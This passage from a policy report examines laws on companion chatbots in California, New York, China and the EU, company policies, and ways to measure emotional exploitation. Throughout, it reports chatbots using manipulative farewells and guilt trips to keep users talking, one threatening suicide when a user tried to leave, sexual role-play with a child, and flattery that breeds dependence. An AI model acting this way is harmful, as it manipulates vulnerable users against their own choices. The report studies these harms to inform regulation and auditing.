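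SB 243 doesn't name a state agency to enforce it, so enforcement depends largely on private lawsuits. A short search in early December 2026 found one such lawsuit. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reports that a mother is suing over her nine-year-old daughter's use of PolyBuzz. That app had the highest rate of manipulative farewells in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. The mother alleges that a YouTube advertisement drew the girl to the app, where she then spent days in sexually explicit role-play with a chatbot. The developer did not respond to a request for comment.

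Even if every allegation in the case is true, some of SB 243's protections may not apply. Its duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, and the girl's lawyer says nobody checked her age. Its rules on sexual content cover images and direct suggestions that a minor engage in sexual conduct, so they may not cover written role-play. The law also requires operators to warn all users that these chatbots may not suit some minors. The mother may have a stronger claim under this rule, as the lawyer says the girl saw no warning.

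Other laws have had more effect so far. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and a €5 million European privacy fine within 14 months. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI and a letter in which 42 state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

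### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with stricter ones. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*), so they can no longer avoid these duties by not knowing which users are children.

The final text, hosted by CalMatters (2026), sets defaults for children that only a parent can change. These defaults limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and stop the chatbot from carrying memories between conversations, with some exceptions for children 16 and over. Operators must also assess risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. Public prosecutors can seek up to \$5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and \$15,000 for an intentional one.

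Adam's Law also restores independent audits, but operators with annual revenue under \$500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, including some of those that most often tried to keep users from leaving when they said goodbye.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until 1 July. It deletes SB 243's duties towards minors with no obvious delay, so California may have neither set of duties in force for six months.

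### New York, China, the European Union and the FTC

New York's law took effect first, in November 2025. Like SB 243, it requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires operators to tell users of all ages that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. The state's attorney general enforces the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 was the first such law with protections specifically for minors.

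China's rules have a wider reach. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies adopted the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the measures came into force on 15 July. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

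The draft that China's regulators published for comment in December 2025 was unusually direct about dependence. It would bar providers from designing services to cause addiction or replace social interaction. Providers would also have to remind users to pause after two hours and could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave an emotional companionship service.

The EU AI Act has banned some manipulation of adults as well as children since February 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques only if they materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

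The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so it could cover behaviour that emerges from training. However, a company might argue that a tactic nobody intended was not "purposefully" manipulative. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but it doesn't list loneliness.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement, develop characters, and test for harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry could produce the internal evidence needed to show whether a company chose a cue because it keeps users engaged, but it doesn't prohibit anything. The inquiry is separate from the complaint in Mills's headline, which asks the FTC to act.

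### Telling users that it is a machine

Disclosure rules are unlikely to prevent attachment. People who download a companion app already know it's a machine. Kleinert and colleagues found that an AI label reduces closeness but doesn't prevent it. In the British trial, participants knew they were talking to an AI, and those with warm chatbots were still sadder when the conversations ended.

For adults, SB 243 requires an AI notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, so an app that openly advertises AI companions may never have to show one. The EU's disclosure rule makes a similar exception when it's obvious that the user is dealing with an AI.

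Notices may still help people who are confused about what they are talking to. The Assembly committee describes a Belgian man who reportedly came to believe that a chatbot was a real person before he died by suicide. But it is unclear whether a reminder every three hours would change such a belief.

### Limiting time

People in the loneliness trials would rarely have seen a three-hour reminder. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people used ChatGPT for only a few minutes a day on average. The French participants, who became lonelier than the control group, only had to have one personal conversation a day. If such conversations do harm, much of it could happen well before the first reminder.

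Adam's Law is stronger because it sets a two-hour daily limit instead of suggesting a break. That should reduce use among the heaviest users. However, the limit covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a child who reaches it can open another company's app.

The benefit of cutting use is also uncertain. People in the Stanford trial benefited slightly from giving up AI, but they were adults who mostly used it for work. Heavy use is linked to loneliness but may not cause it.

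### Banning particular behaviours

Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from doing certain things with children. The list includes:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- simulating romantic interest
- asking for purchases to maintain the relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
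- praising or flattering the child excessively.

The ban on discouraging breaks has the best evidence, because manipulative farewells kept adults chatting in randomised experiments. The ban also seems practical, since Flourish operated without them. A regulator could check for manipulative farewells cheaply by repeating the audit, which didn't cover long-standing users.

The evidence for banning claims of consciousness is indirect. Peters and colleagues found that such claims may slightly change the brain's response to feedback, but nobody has tested whether banning them would make children less attached to chatbots.

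Turning off a chatbot's memory may do even less, since memory made little difference in the British trial. But the participants were adults who had short daily chats, so the result may not apply to a teenager who has confided in one character for a year.

The EU ban covers adults, but it requires significant harm, which probably excludes most of the behaviour in the farewell experiments. The most effective message kept people for about 80 extra seconds, and that is hard to call significant harm. A chatbot that threatens suicide when a user tries to leave, as one young woman described to Chen and Hiniker, would be a much stronger case. Small harms to very many people are harder to fit under the ban, because it concerns decisions that seriously harm someone.

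### Restricting what developers train for

Banning specific behaviours doesn't remove the incentive behind them. If a company still rewards a chatbot for longer conversations during training, the chatbot may learn a tactic that isn't banned. Williams and colleagues saw this kind of substitution in their simulated travel bookings.

Neither California law directly restricts what companies can reward during training. Adam's Law may do so indirectly, because it lets operators use children's personal information only for a few purposes, such as providing the service the child requested. Training a chatbot on children's conversations to make it more engaging might not qualify. A company could argue that improving the chatbot is part of providing it, and a court would have to decide.

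The draft Chinese ban on designing for addiction addresses the cause more directly, but a ban on design goals is easy to evade because few companies would write "addiction" in a design document. Meta's published aim for its AI characters, for example, was to improve engagement. To enforce the ban, regulators would need to see a company's reward signals and experiment results.

A broad ban on training for engagement would also block harmless improvements, since people use a better product more. A narrower rule could bar companies from rewarding a chatbot for messages that users send after saying goodbye. That would remove one incentive to keep users from leaving, but not the incentive to flatter them or act needy earlier in the conversation.

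### Protecting minors

Lawmakers have focused on children partly because of several alarming cases. The Assembly committee describes a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and an autistic 17-year-old in Texas who withdrew from his family. These accounts come largely from lawsuits and can't show how often such harm occurs or whether the chatbot caused it.

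The main trials of loneliness and attachment recruited adults, so there is little direct evidence on whether these rules would help children. The case for the rules depends more on how severe the harm could be and on children's limited ability to protect themselves. That can justify acting before trials exist, but acting early makes it important to measure the effects afterwards.

Age checks are the most practical part of Adam's Law. Under a related California law, phones and app stores will pass a user's age bracket to the app. Eichen and Leong note that a chatbot on a website may need another method, such as estimating age from a face or checking identity documents. Proposed state regulations for the underlying standard would not accept a user's stated age. These checks should identify more children than SB 243's "knows" standard, but they would somewhat reduce everyone's privacy.

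### What companies require of their own chatbots

Some companies have published rules on emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the guidelines for how its models should behave. The section discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing before releasing new models.

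OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. In difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and decided which replies were acceptable. The tests also didn't measure whether users became less dependent.

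Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend who cares about us is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. This contrast is close to the distinction between liking and wanting. The constitution also says Claude can give emotional support but should help users find other sources of support too.

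In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18. Outsiders can check this rule more easily than a general aim of avoiding dependence.

All of these policies are voluntary, and companies can change them when they cost too much. The policies are also easier to adopt for a general assistant than for a companion app, because the app's customers are paying for a relationship.

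### The autonomy objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed SB 243's original limit on rewards and engagement. In comments quoted in the Senate analysis, it argued that this restriction on speech would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in US constitutional law, which would require the state to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify stopping adults from using them as they wished.

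The evidence partly supports this objection. Most average effects in the trials were small, and many participants weren't strongly drawn to continue. The dropped clause was also so broad that, read literally, it could have stopped a language-learning companion from suggesting daily practice.

But respect for autonomy is also a reason to ban some tactics. A user who types "I have to go" has made a choice, and a chatbot that pretends to be hurt pressures them to reverse it. A rule against resisting goodbyes would make it easier for adults to stop talking to a companion without limiting how long they could talk. It is much easier to defend than a rule against warmth, because many users want warmth and it did not measurably harm health in the British trial.

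### Comfort for isolated people

Rules that make companion chatbots less warm or cap adults' use could also deprive isolated people of their main source of comfort. Without trials on committed users, regulators can't know whether the most isolated would seek out other people instead.

This is a good argument against broad restrictions on adults but a weak one against banning guilt trips. In the farewell experiments, neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed longer. A companion could therefore stop using these tactics without becoming less comforting.

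Adam's Law is harder to defend where it covers emotional support. A chatbot that listens kindly to a lonely teenager might seem to encourage reliance on it for that support, so a cautious company could make it deflect every personal question. The law allows chatbots to provide information about abuse and neglect, but some teenagers may want to talk before they are ready to contact an adult.

### Vague definitions and exemptions

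Industry groups argued that SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot was too vague. They asked whether a chatbot that conducts practice job interviews meets a user's "social needs". The Assembly committee replied that the term comes from psychology, where it refers to belonging through friendship, family and romance. It said a practice interview wouldn't normally count.

That reply works for the easy example but not for the difficult ones. The same assistant can help someone with a spreadsheet in the morning and discuss a divorce at night. A company can't always know in advance which users will treat the assistant as a friend, although it could apply the rules to every conversation.

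Exempting general assistants such as ChatGPT would make the law clearer but much weaker, because people in the British trial who had turned to AI for company had mostly used these products. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are seeking state rules that would exempt some of their key products.

Manipulation is harder to define than a companion chatbot. Adam's Law defines a "dark pattern" as a design choice that substantially impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. But it bans dark patterns only in the design of the safety features and controls set out in the law, so the ban may not cover manipulative conversations. The list of specific behaviours is clearer, though terms such as "excessive praise" will still need interpretation. Companies and regulators could make these terms more precise by agreeing on test conversations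 and on which replies count as violations.

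## How exploitation could be measured

Researchers and companies have several ways to test chatbots and their users for emotional reliance. None of these tests covers all four steps from a cue to harm, and each produces a different kind of false alarm.

| Method | What it catches | Typical false alarm | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted audit | Replies that resist a goodbye or invite a relationship | A character whose author wanted it to be jealous | Anyone with an account |
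| Test with simulated users | Replies that break a company's rules on emotional reliance | A kind reply that a strict grader rejects | The company, or outsiders using their own rules |
| Questionnaire | How strong a bond a user feels | A contented user with a high score | Researchers who can recruit users |
| Log classifier | Messages that express dependence or distress | Ordinary friendly talk | The company, or researchers with donated chats |
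| Service-wide estimate | How common such messages are | Some of the many users with no problem | Only the company |

### Testing the chatbot

Scripted audits are cheap and fairly precise. In the audit of companion apps, each app received 200 goodbyes, enough to estimate Replika's 31% rate of manipulative replies to within about six percentage points. Kirk and colleagues' 100 test prompts measure relationship-seeking in a similar way.

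An auditor could test for manipulation aimed only at vulnerable users, which tests with new accounts would miss, by using one account to describe loneliness for a week and another to discuss football, then sending the same goodbyes from both. If the first account received more pleas to stay, that would suggest the system targets vulnerable users.

OpenAI tests its models in longer conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model says. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports emotional reliance scores of 85.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, 98.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models aren't reliably better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the newest one found in searches in early December 2026, reports that Astra improved on Sol in this test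 and in a separate test for users under 18.

The 95.3% score counts single messages, so the chance of a violation somewhere in a long conversation can be much higher than 4.7%. If violations were spread at random, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 62% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.953²⁰). The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because violations probably cluster in a few conversations and OpenAI deliberately makes the test conversations difficult.

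Scores from different months are hard to compare. In October 2025, OpenAI gave the August version of GPT-5 a score of 50.7% on an earlier test of emotional reliance. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave what appears to be the same model 68.8%. The test had probably changed, as OpenAI had warned it might.

The addendum also shows that a test can wrongly suggest a model has become worse. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the difficult conversations (78.5% against 81.2%). But in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, OpenAI estimated with high statistical confidence that the new model gave real users undesirable replies less often.

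Experts also disagree about which replies are acceptable. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. A high score therefore shows that a model follows OpenAI's rules, but is weaker evidence that its replies are good for users.

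### Asking the user

Questionnaires can measure how attached people feel to AI. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). Earlier scales mostly adapted questions about human attachment. This team instead interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to a chatbot, wrote questions from their answers, and tested the questions on 673 Chinese users.

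The resulting 20 questions cover emotional realism, separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. Emotional realism means experiencing the AI's care as genuine even while knowing that it is a program. A scale written for human relationships could easily omit this, because that conflict doesn't usually arise between people.

In the interviews, 33 of the 52 people described reacting badly when their AI was unavailable or lost its memory. Five felt guilty about neglecting it or angry during disagreements. But 45 of the 52 were women and nobody was over 35, so the questions may suit older men less well.

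By design, the HAABI does not rate a bond as good or bad. Someone with a high score may be content, so the scale can't identify exploitation by itself. It would be more useful in a randomised trial, where it could help show whether a particular cue increases separation anxiety without improving anything in the person's life.

### Searching chat logs

Users may not notice their dependence or want to admit it, so some researchers look for signs of it in what users write. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded purely role-play conversations because users may not feel the despair they write for a character.

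Annotators looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as turning to the AI for comfort, letting it judge whether one's feelings are justified, and calling it irreplaceable. They separately recorded harms that seemed to arise from the relationship. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of conversations, but such harms appeared in only 12 conversations (10.5%).

A company that treated every one of these behaviours as a warning sign would therefore flag many people with no visible problem. Two of the behaviours, talking about one's private life and treating the AI as a companion, made up 62% of all instances, and both are normal in a friendship. Another is saying that the AI makes one feel less alone, which is usually a benefit.

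The harm labels also need careful reading. One woman became upset when her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. The annotators counted her distress as co-occurring harm, though the advice was sensible. Dependency is listed as a harm and emotional dependence as a behaviour, so the two lists overlap partly by definition.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open AI models could find the 14 behaviours automatically. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most true cases and most of its flags are correct. At least one set-up reached the team's threshold of 0.70 for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The models never detected the other two, which were compulsively returning to the AI and no longer needing to talk to other people. Both are central to worries about exploitation, but the data contained only one instance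 of the first and five of the second.

These scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The team chose the best of many set-ups using the same conversations on which it reports the results. It also tested the detectors on samples in which one message in five showed the behaviour, whereas the real rates were far lower. The best detector of emotional dependence, with an F1 score of 0.784, shows how much this matters:

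1. Its published scores imply that it found about 78% of true cases and wrongly flagged about 5.4% of other messages.
2. In the full set of conversations, about 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence. That is 140 in every 10,000, of which the detector would find about 110.
3. It would also wrongly flag about 530 of the remaining 9,860.
4. Only 110 of its 640 flags, or 17%, would be correct.

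The true figure could be higher because half of the test's negative examples showed other kinds of reliance, which are easy to confuse with dependence. If all the mistaken flags came from those examples, about 55% of flags would be correct. Either way, too many flags would be wrong to justify restricting someone's account. Nguyen and colleagues argue that automated detection alone shouldn't trigger serious interventions, since interrupting a supportive relationship can do harm.

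A company could reduce false alarms by looking for patterns that recur over weeks. OpenAI already has a system for recognising risks that become clear only over time, but says the system focuses on self-harm and harm to others.

### Estimating attachment across a service

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show heightened emotional attachment, and a search in early December 2026 found no newer estimate. OpenAI also estimated that 0.03% of messages show such attachment, which Gizmodo converts into 5.4 million messages a week. If these all came from the roughly 1.2 million attached users, each sent four or five a week on average. That rate could mean anything from a passing remark to a serious attachment.

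OpenAI looks for signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It acknowledges that these signs are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results a lot, and that catching enough true cases means accepting some false positives. It gives no error rates for its detection system.

Those rates matter because true cases are rare. If 0.03% of messages are true cases, a detector that finds 78% of them must wrongly flag fewer than about one in 4,000 messages for at least half its flags to be correct. In testing, the emotional dependence detector above wrongly flagged one in 19. OpenAI's system is presumably better, but outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

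Other companies use different measures. Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. These are shares of conversations, so they can't show whether Claude's users are more or less attached than ChatGPT's.

Averages also hide the people most likely to be at risk, so a company could report a falling average while its most dependent users got worse. MIT Media Lab reports that, in its joint research with OpenAI, emotional use of ChatGPT was rare overall but made up much of the activity of a small group of heavy voice users. In the donated companion chats, five of the 114 conversations contained 61% of the messages that showed possible overreliance.

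### Why time spent and satisfaction are poor measures

Suppose two people each spend an hour a day with the same companion app and give it five stars. One is housebound and used to spend that hour alone, while the other used to spend it with friends. Their usage and ratings data would be identical, although the app may have improved one person's life and made the other's worse.

Time spent can't show exploitation by itself, because it rises both when a product gets better and when it gets harder to leave. Satisfaction ratings don't solve this problem, as the French loneliness trial showed, because people rate the conversation they had and not what they would otherwise have done.

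A company could test whether a cue such as an "I miss you" notification exploits users by removing it for a randomly chosen half of them for two months. If those users spent less time on the app and were no worse off than the rest, the notifications had been keeping them on the app without benefiting them. If they became lonelier, the notifications were probably part of what they valued.

Researchers could also ask people in advance how much time they want to spend on the app. Someone who plans on an hour and spends an hour is probably getting what they want, while someone who keeps overriding their own 20-minute limit may not be, even if both rate the app highly.

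### The missing physiological experiment

None of these methods can show whether a chatbot affects bonding physiology. An experiment that could do so would randomly assign adults to one of four activities:

- texting with a chatbot
- speaking with the same chatbot through a synthetic voice
- speaking with a trained human partner by phone
- doing a non-social task that includes reading aloud, so that speech alone can't explain a difference in heart activity.

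The team would also vary one cue within each chatbot group. For half the people, the chatbot would express affection and say it had looked forward to talking. For the other half, it would be equally helpful but say neither of these things.

Participants would have two 20-minute sessions a week for at least four weeks, because a single meeting reveals little about a bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is feasible. In that study, 110 companion users talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks, and 76% stayed to the end. From the third week, their views of the generic chatbot began to resemble their views of their own companions. A laboratory chatbot may therefore reasonably stand in for a commercial one, although people might also just come to rate all chatbots alike over time.

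The team would take bodily measurements at the first, middle and last sessions, always in the afternoon. Saliva often contains too little oxytocin to detect, so a nurse would draw blood before, during and after the session through a thin tube inserted half an hour earlier, so the stress of the needle has time to fade. The laboratory would measure oxytocin by mass spectrometry with a narrow mass range, without knowing which group each sample came from. The team could measure cortisol in saliva taken before the session and about 25 minutes after it began. A chest strap would record heart activity, and the main comparison would use periods of silence before and after the conversation.

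The behavioural measure should require participants to give up money to keep access, because they can say they would miss a chatbot without giving up anything. On the last day, each person would choose repeatedly between another week with their partner or task and a cash payment, which would range from \$1 to \$50. A computer would then carry out one of these choices at random, so it would be in each person's interest to answer honestly. If the affectionate version raised the payment people required to give up access but not their enjoyment of the sessions, that would be better evidence of wanting without liking than any rating of sadness. Measuring loneliness and time spent with other people, at the end and a month later, would show whether anyone was worse off.

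This design could show that the affectionate cue changes both hormone levels and choices, but proving that the hormones caused the change in choices would require blocking the hormonal response.

### How many people it would need

The standard formula for comparing two groups is n = 2(a + b)²/d². Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect size in standard deviations. The value a depends on how strict the test for significance is, and b on how likely the study should be to detect a real effect. The conventional choices are a 5% false-positive rate (a = 1.96) and an 80% chance of detection (b = 0.84). For a small effect of 0.2:

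1. A single comparison needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.2², or 392 people per group.
2. This experiment has four planned comparisons: text against the non-social task, voice against text, human against voice, and affectionate against plain. Sharing the 5% between them raises a to 2.50 and the number to 558 per group.
3. Four groups of 558 make 2,232 people. The last comparison needs nobody extra, because it pools the two chatbot groups and splits them in half.
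4. If 24% dropped out, as in the study by Hwang and colleagues, the team would have to recruit about 2,900.

The robot hormone studies were far smaller. The last column of the table gives the smallest effect that each study had an 80% chance of detecting in a single comparison of its main groups. For the proposed experiment, it gives the smallest effect that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting in each of its four comparisons.

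| Study | People | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| AIBO and dogs | 19, each meeting both | 0.7 |
| LOVOT owners and non-owners | 47 | 0.8 |
| HuggieBot | 52, in five groups | 1.3 |
| PARO | 83 | 0.7 |
| Proposed experiment | 2,232 | 0.2 |

A study with PARO's group sizes would detect a true effect of 0.2 only about one time in eight. When it did detect the effect, it would overestimate it, because a difference has to reach about 0.5 to be significant in a study that small. So the robot studies could at best rule out very large effects, and their null results provide almost no evidence about small ones.

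The number of people the experiment needs depends on how good the measurements are. If half the variation in oxytocin readings were noise, it would need twice as many people. Adjusting for each person's reading from before the session would cut the number by a quarter if the earlier and later readings correlated at 0.5.

Three blood samples at each of three sessions would also require about 20,000 oxytocin tests. A cheaper version could take blood from 100 randomly chosen people per group and collect all other measures from everyone. It would detect only oxytocin effects of about 0.4 or more, but would still be much better than the existing robot studies. A small pilot should come first, to check that the laboratory can detect oxytocin in most samples.

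### What company records could show

Evidence of why a commercial chatbot behaves as it does is inside companies, and three kinds of record would be especially useful.

Reward definitions show which signals a company trained its model to increase and how heavily it weighted each one. An auditor could check, for example, whether a message sent after a goodbye counted as a success.

Records of A/B tests show which version won and what the company knew when it chose. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum offers a rare public look at such a record. Early measurements suggested, with low statistical confidence, that GPT-5.1 Instant handled emotional reliance somewhat worse than the version it replaced. OpenAI released it while continuing to investigate. That isn't evidence of exploitation, since OpenAI was measuring a risk and published the result. But records showing that a company repeatedly kept versions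 that increased both retention and dependence would be strong evidence of selection.

The third kind is retention broken down by vulnerability. Suppose a new version raises retention by 1% overall. That could be a 1% rise for everyone, which would look like a slightly better product. It could also be a rise of 0.5% for 98% of users and 25.5% for the 2% who are most isolated, which would suggest that the change works mainly on people who have nobody else to talk to. Those people might still be benefiting, so the company would also need to check how they were doing.

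To produce that breakdown, a company has to work out which users are vulnerable, and an exploitative system could use a list of lonely people to target them. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same concern about log classifiers, whose output a company could reuse to increase engagement. As a safeguard, an outside auditor could do the analysis on the company's premises and keep the labels away from the teams that train the model.

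### When the chatbot can read the body

Wearable devices could send a chatbot signals from the user's body as they talk. *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface* (Gellisch and Burr, 2025) describes a working prototype. A chest strap sent the time between heartbeats to a small computer, which calculated heart rate variability over the past minute and updated it every five seconds. GPT-4 could fetch the results from a cloud server during a conversation. In demonstrations, it commented on signs of stress and adjusted its tone.

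The prototype shows that it is easy to connect GPT-4 to heart readings with a consumer device and ordinary software. It doesn't show that GPT-4 understood how anyone felt. In the main demonstration, the model asked one easy question and one hard one and compared the heart readings after each. Gellisch and Burr say this wasn't a validated test of stress.

People have less control over how their heart responds than over what they type, so data from a chest strap might show that a user who says "I'm fine" isn't. A system could use that data to suggest a break, or to time a sales offer for when the user is most upset. The chatbot in *Sensed but Not Told* could already adapt its arguments to people's heart rate and pupil size.

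The risk of exploitation is greater if developers train models on users' bodily signals. Developers currently have to infer a cue's emotional effect from clicks, ratings and replies. If they rewarded a model for changes in users' heart activity, training would directly favor cues that produce those changes. Heart rate variability is a rough measure in any single conversation, but the noise would largely average out over millions of conversations, so it would offer little protection.

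A ban on connecting wearables to chatbots would also block good uses, such as helping someone through a panic attack. A narrower approach would process the signal on the user's device, pass on only what the task requires, and ask for consent separately from the app's general terms. Companies could also keep bodily data out of training rewards, engagement tests and advertising. An auditor with access to the reward definitions could check whether the training rewards use this data.
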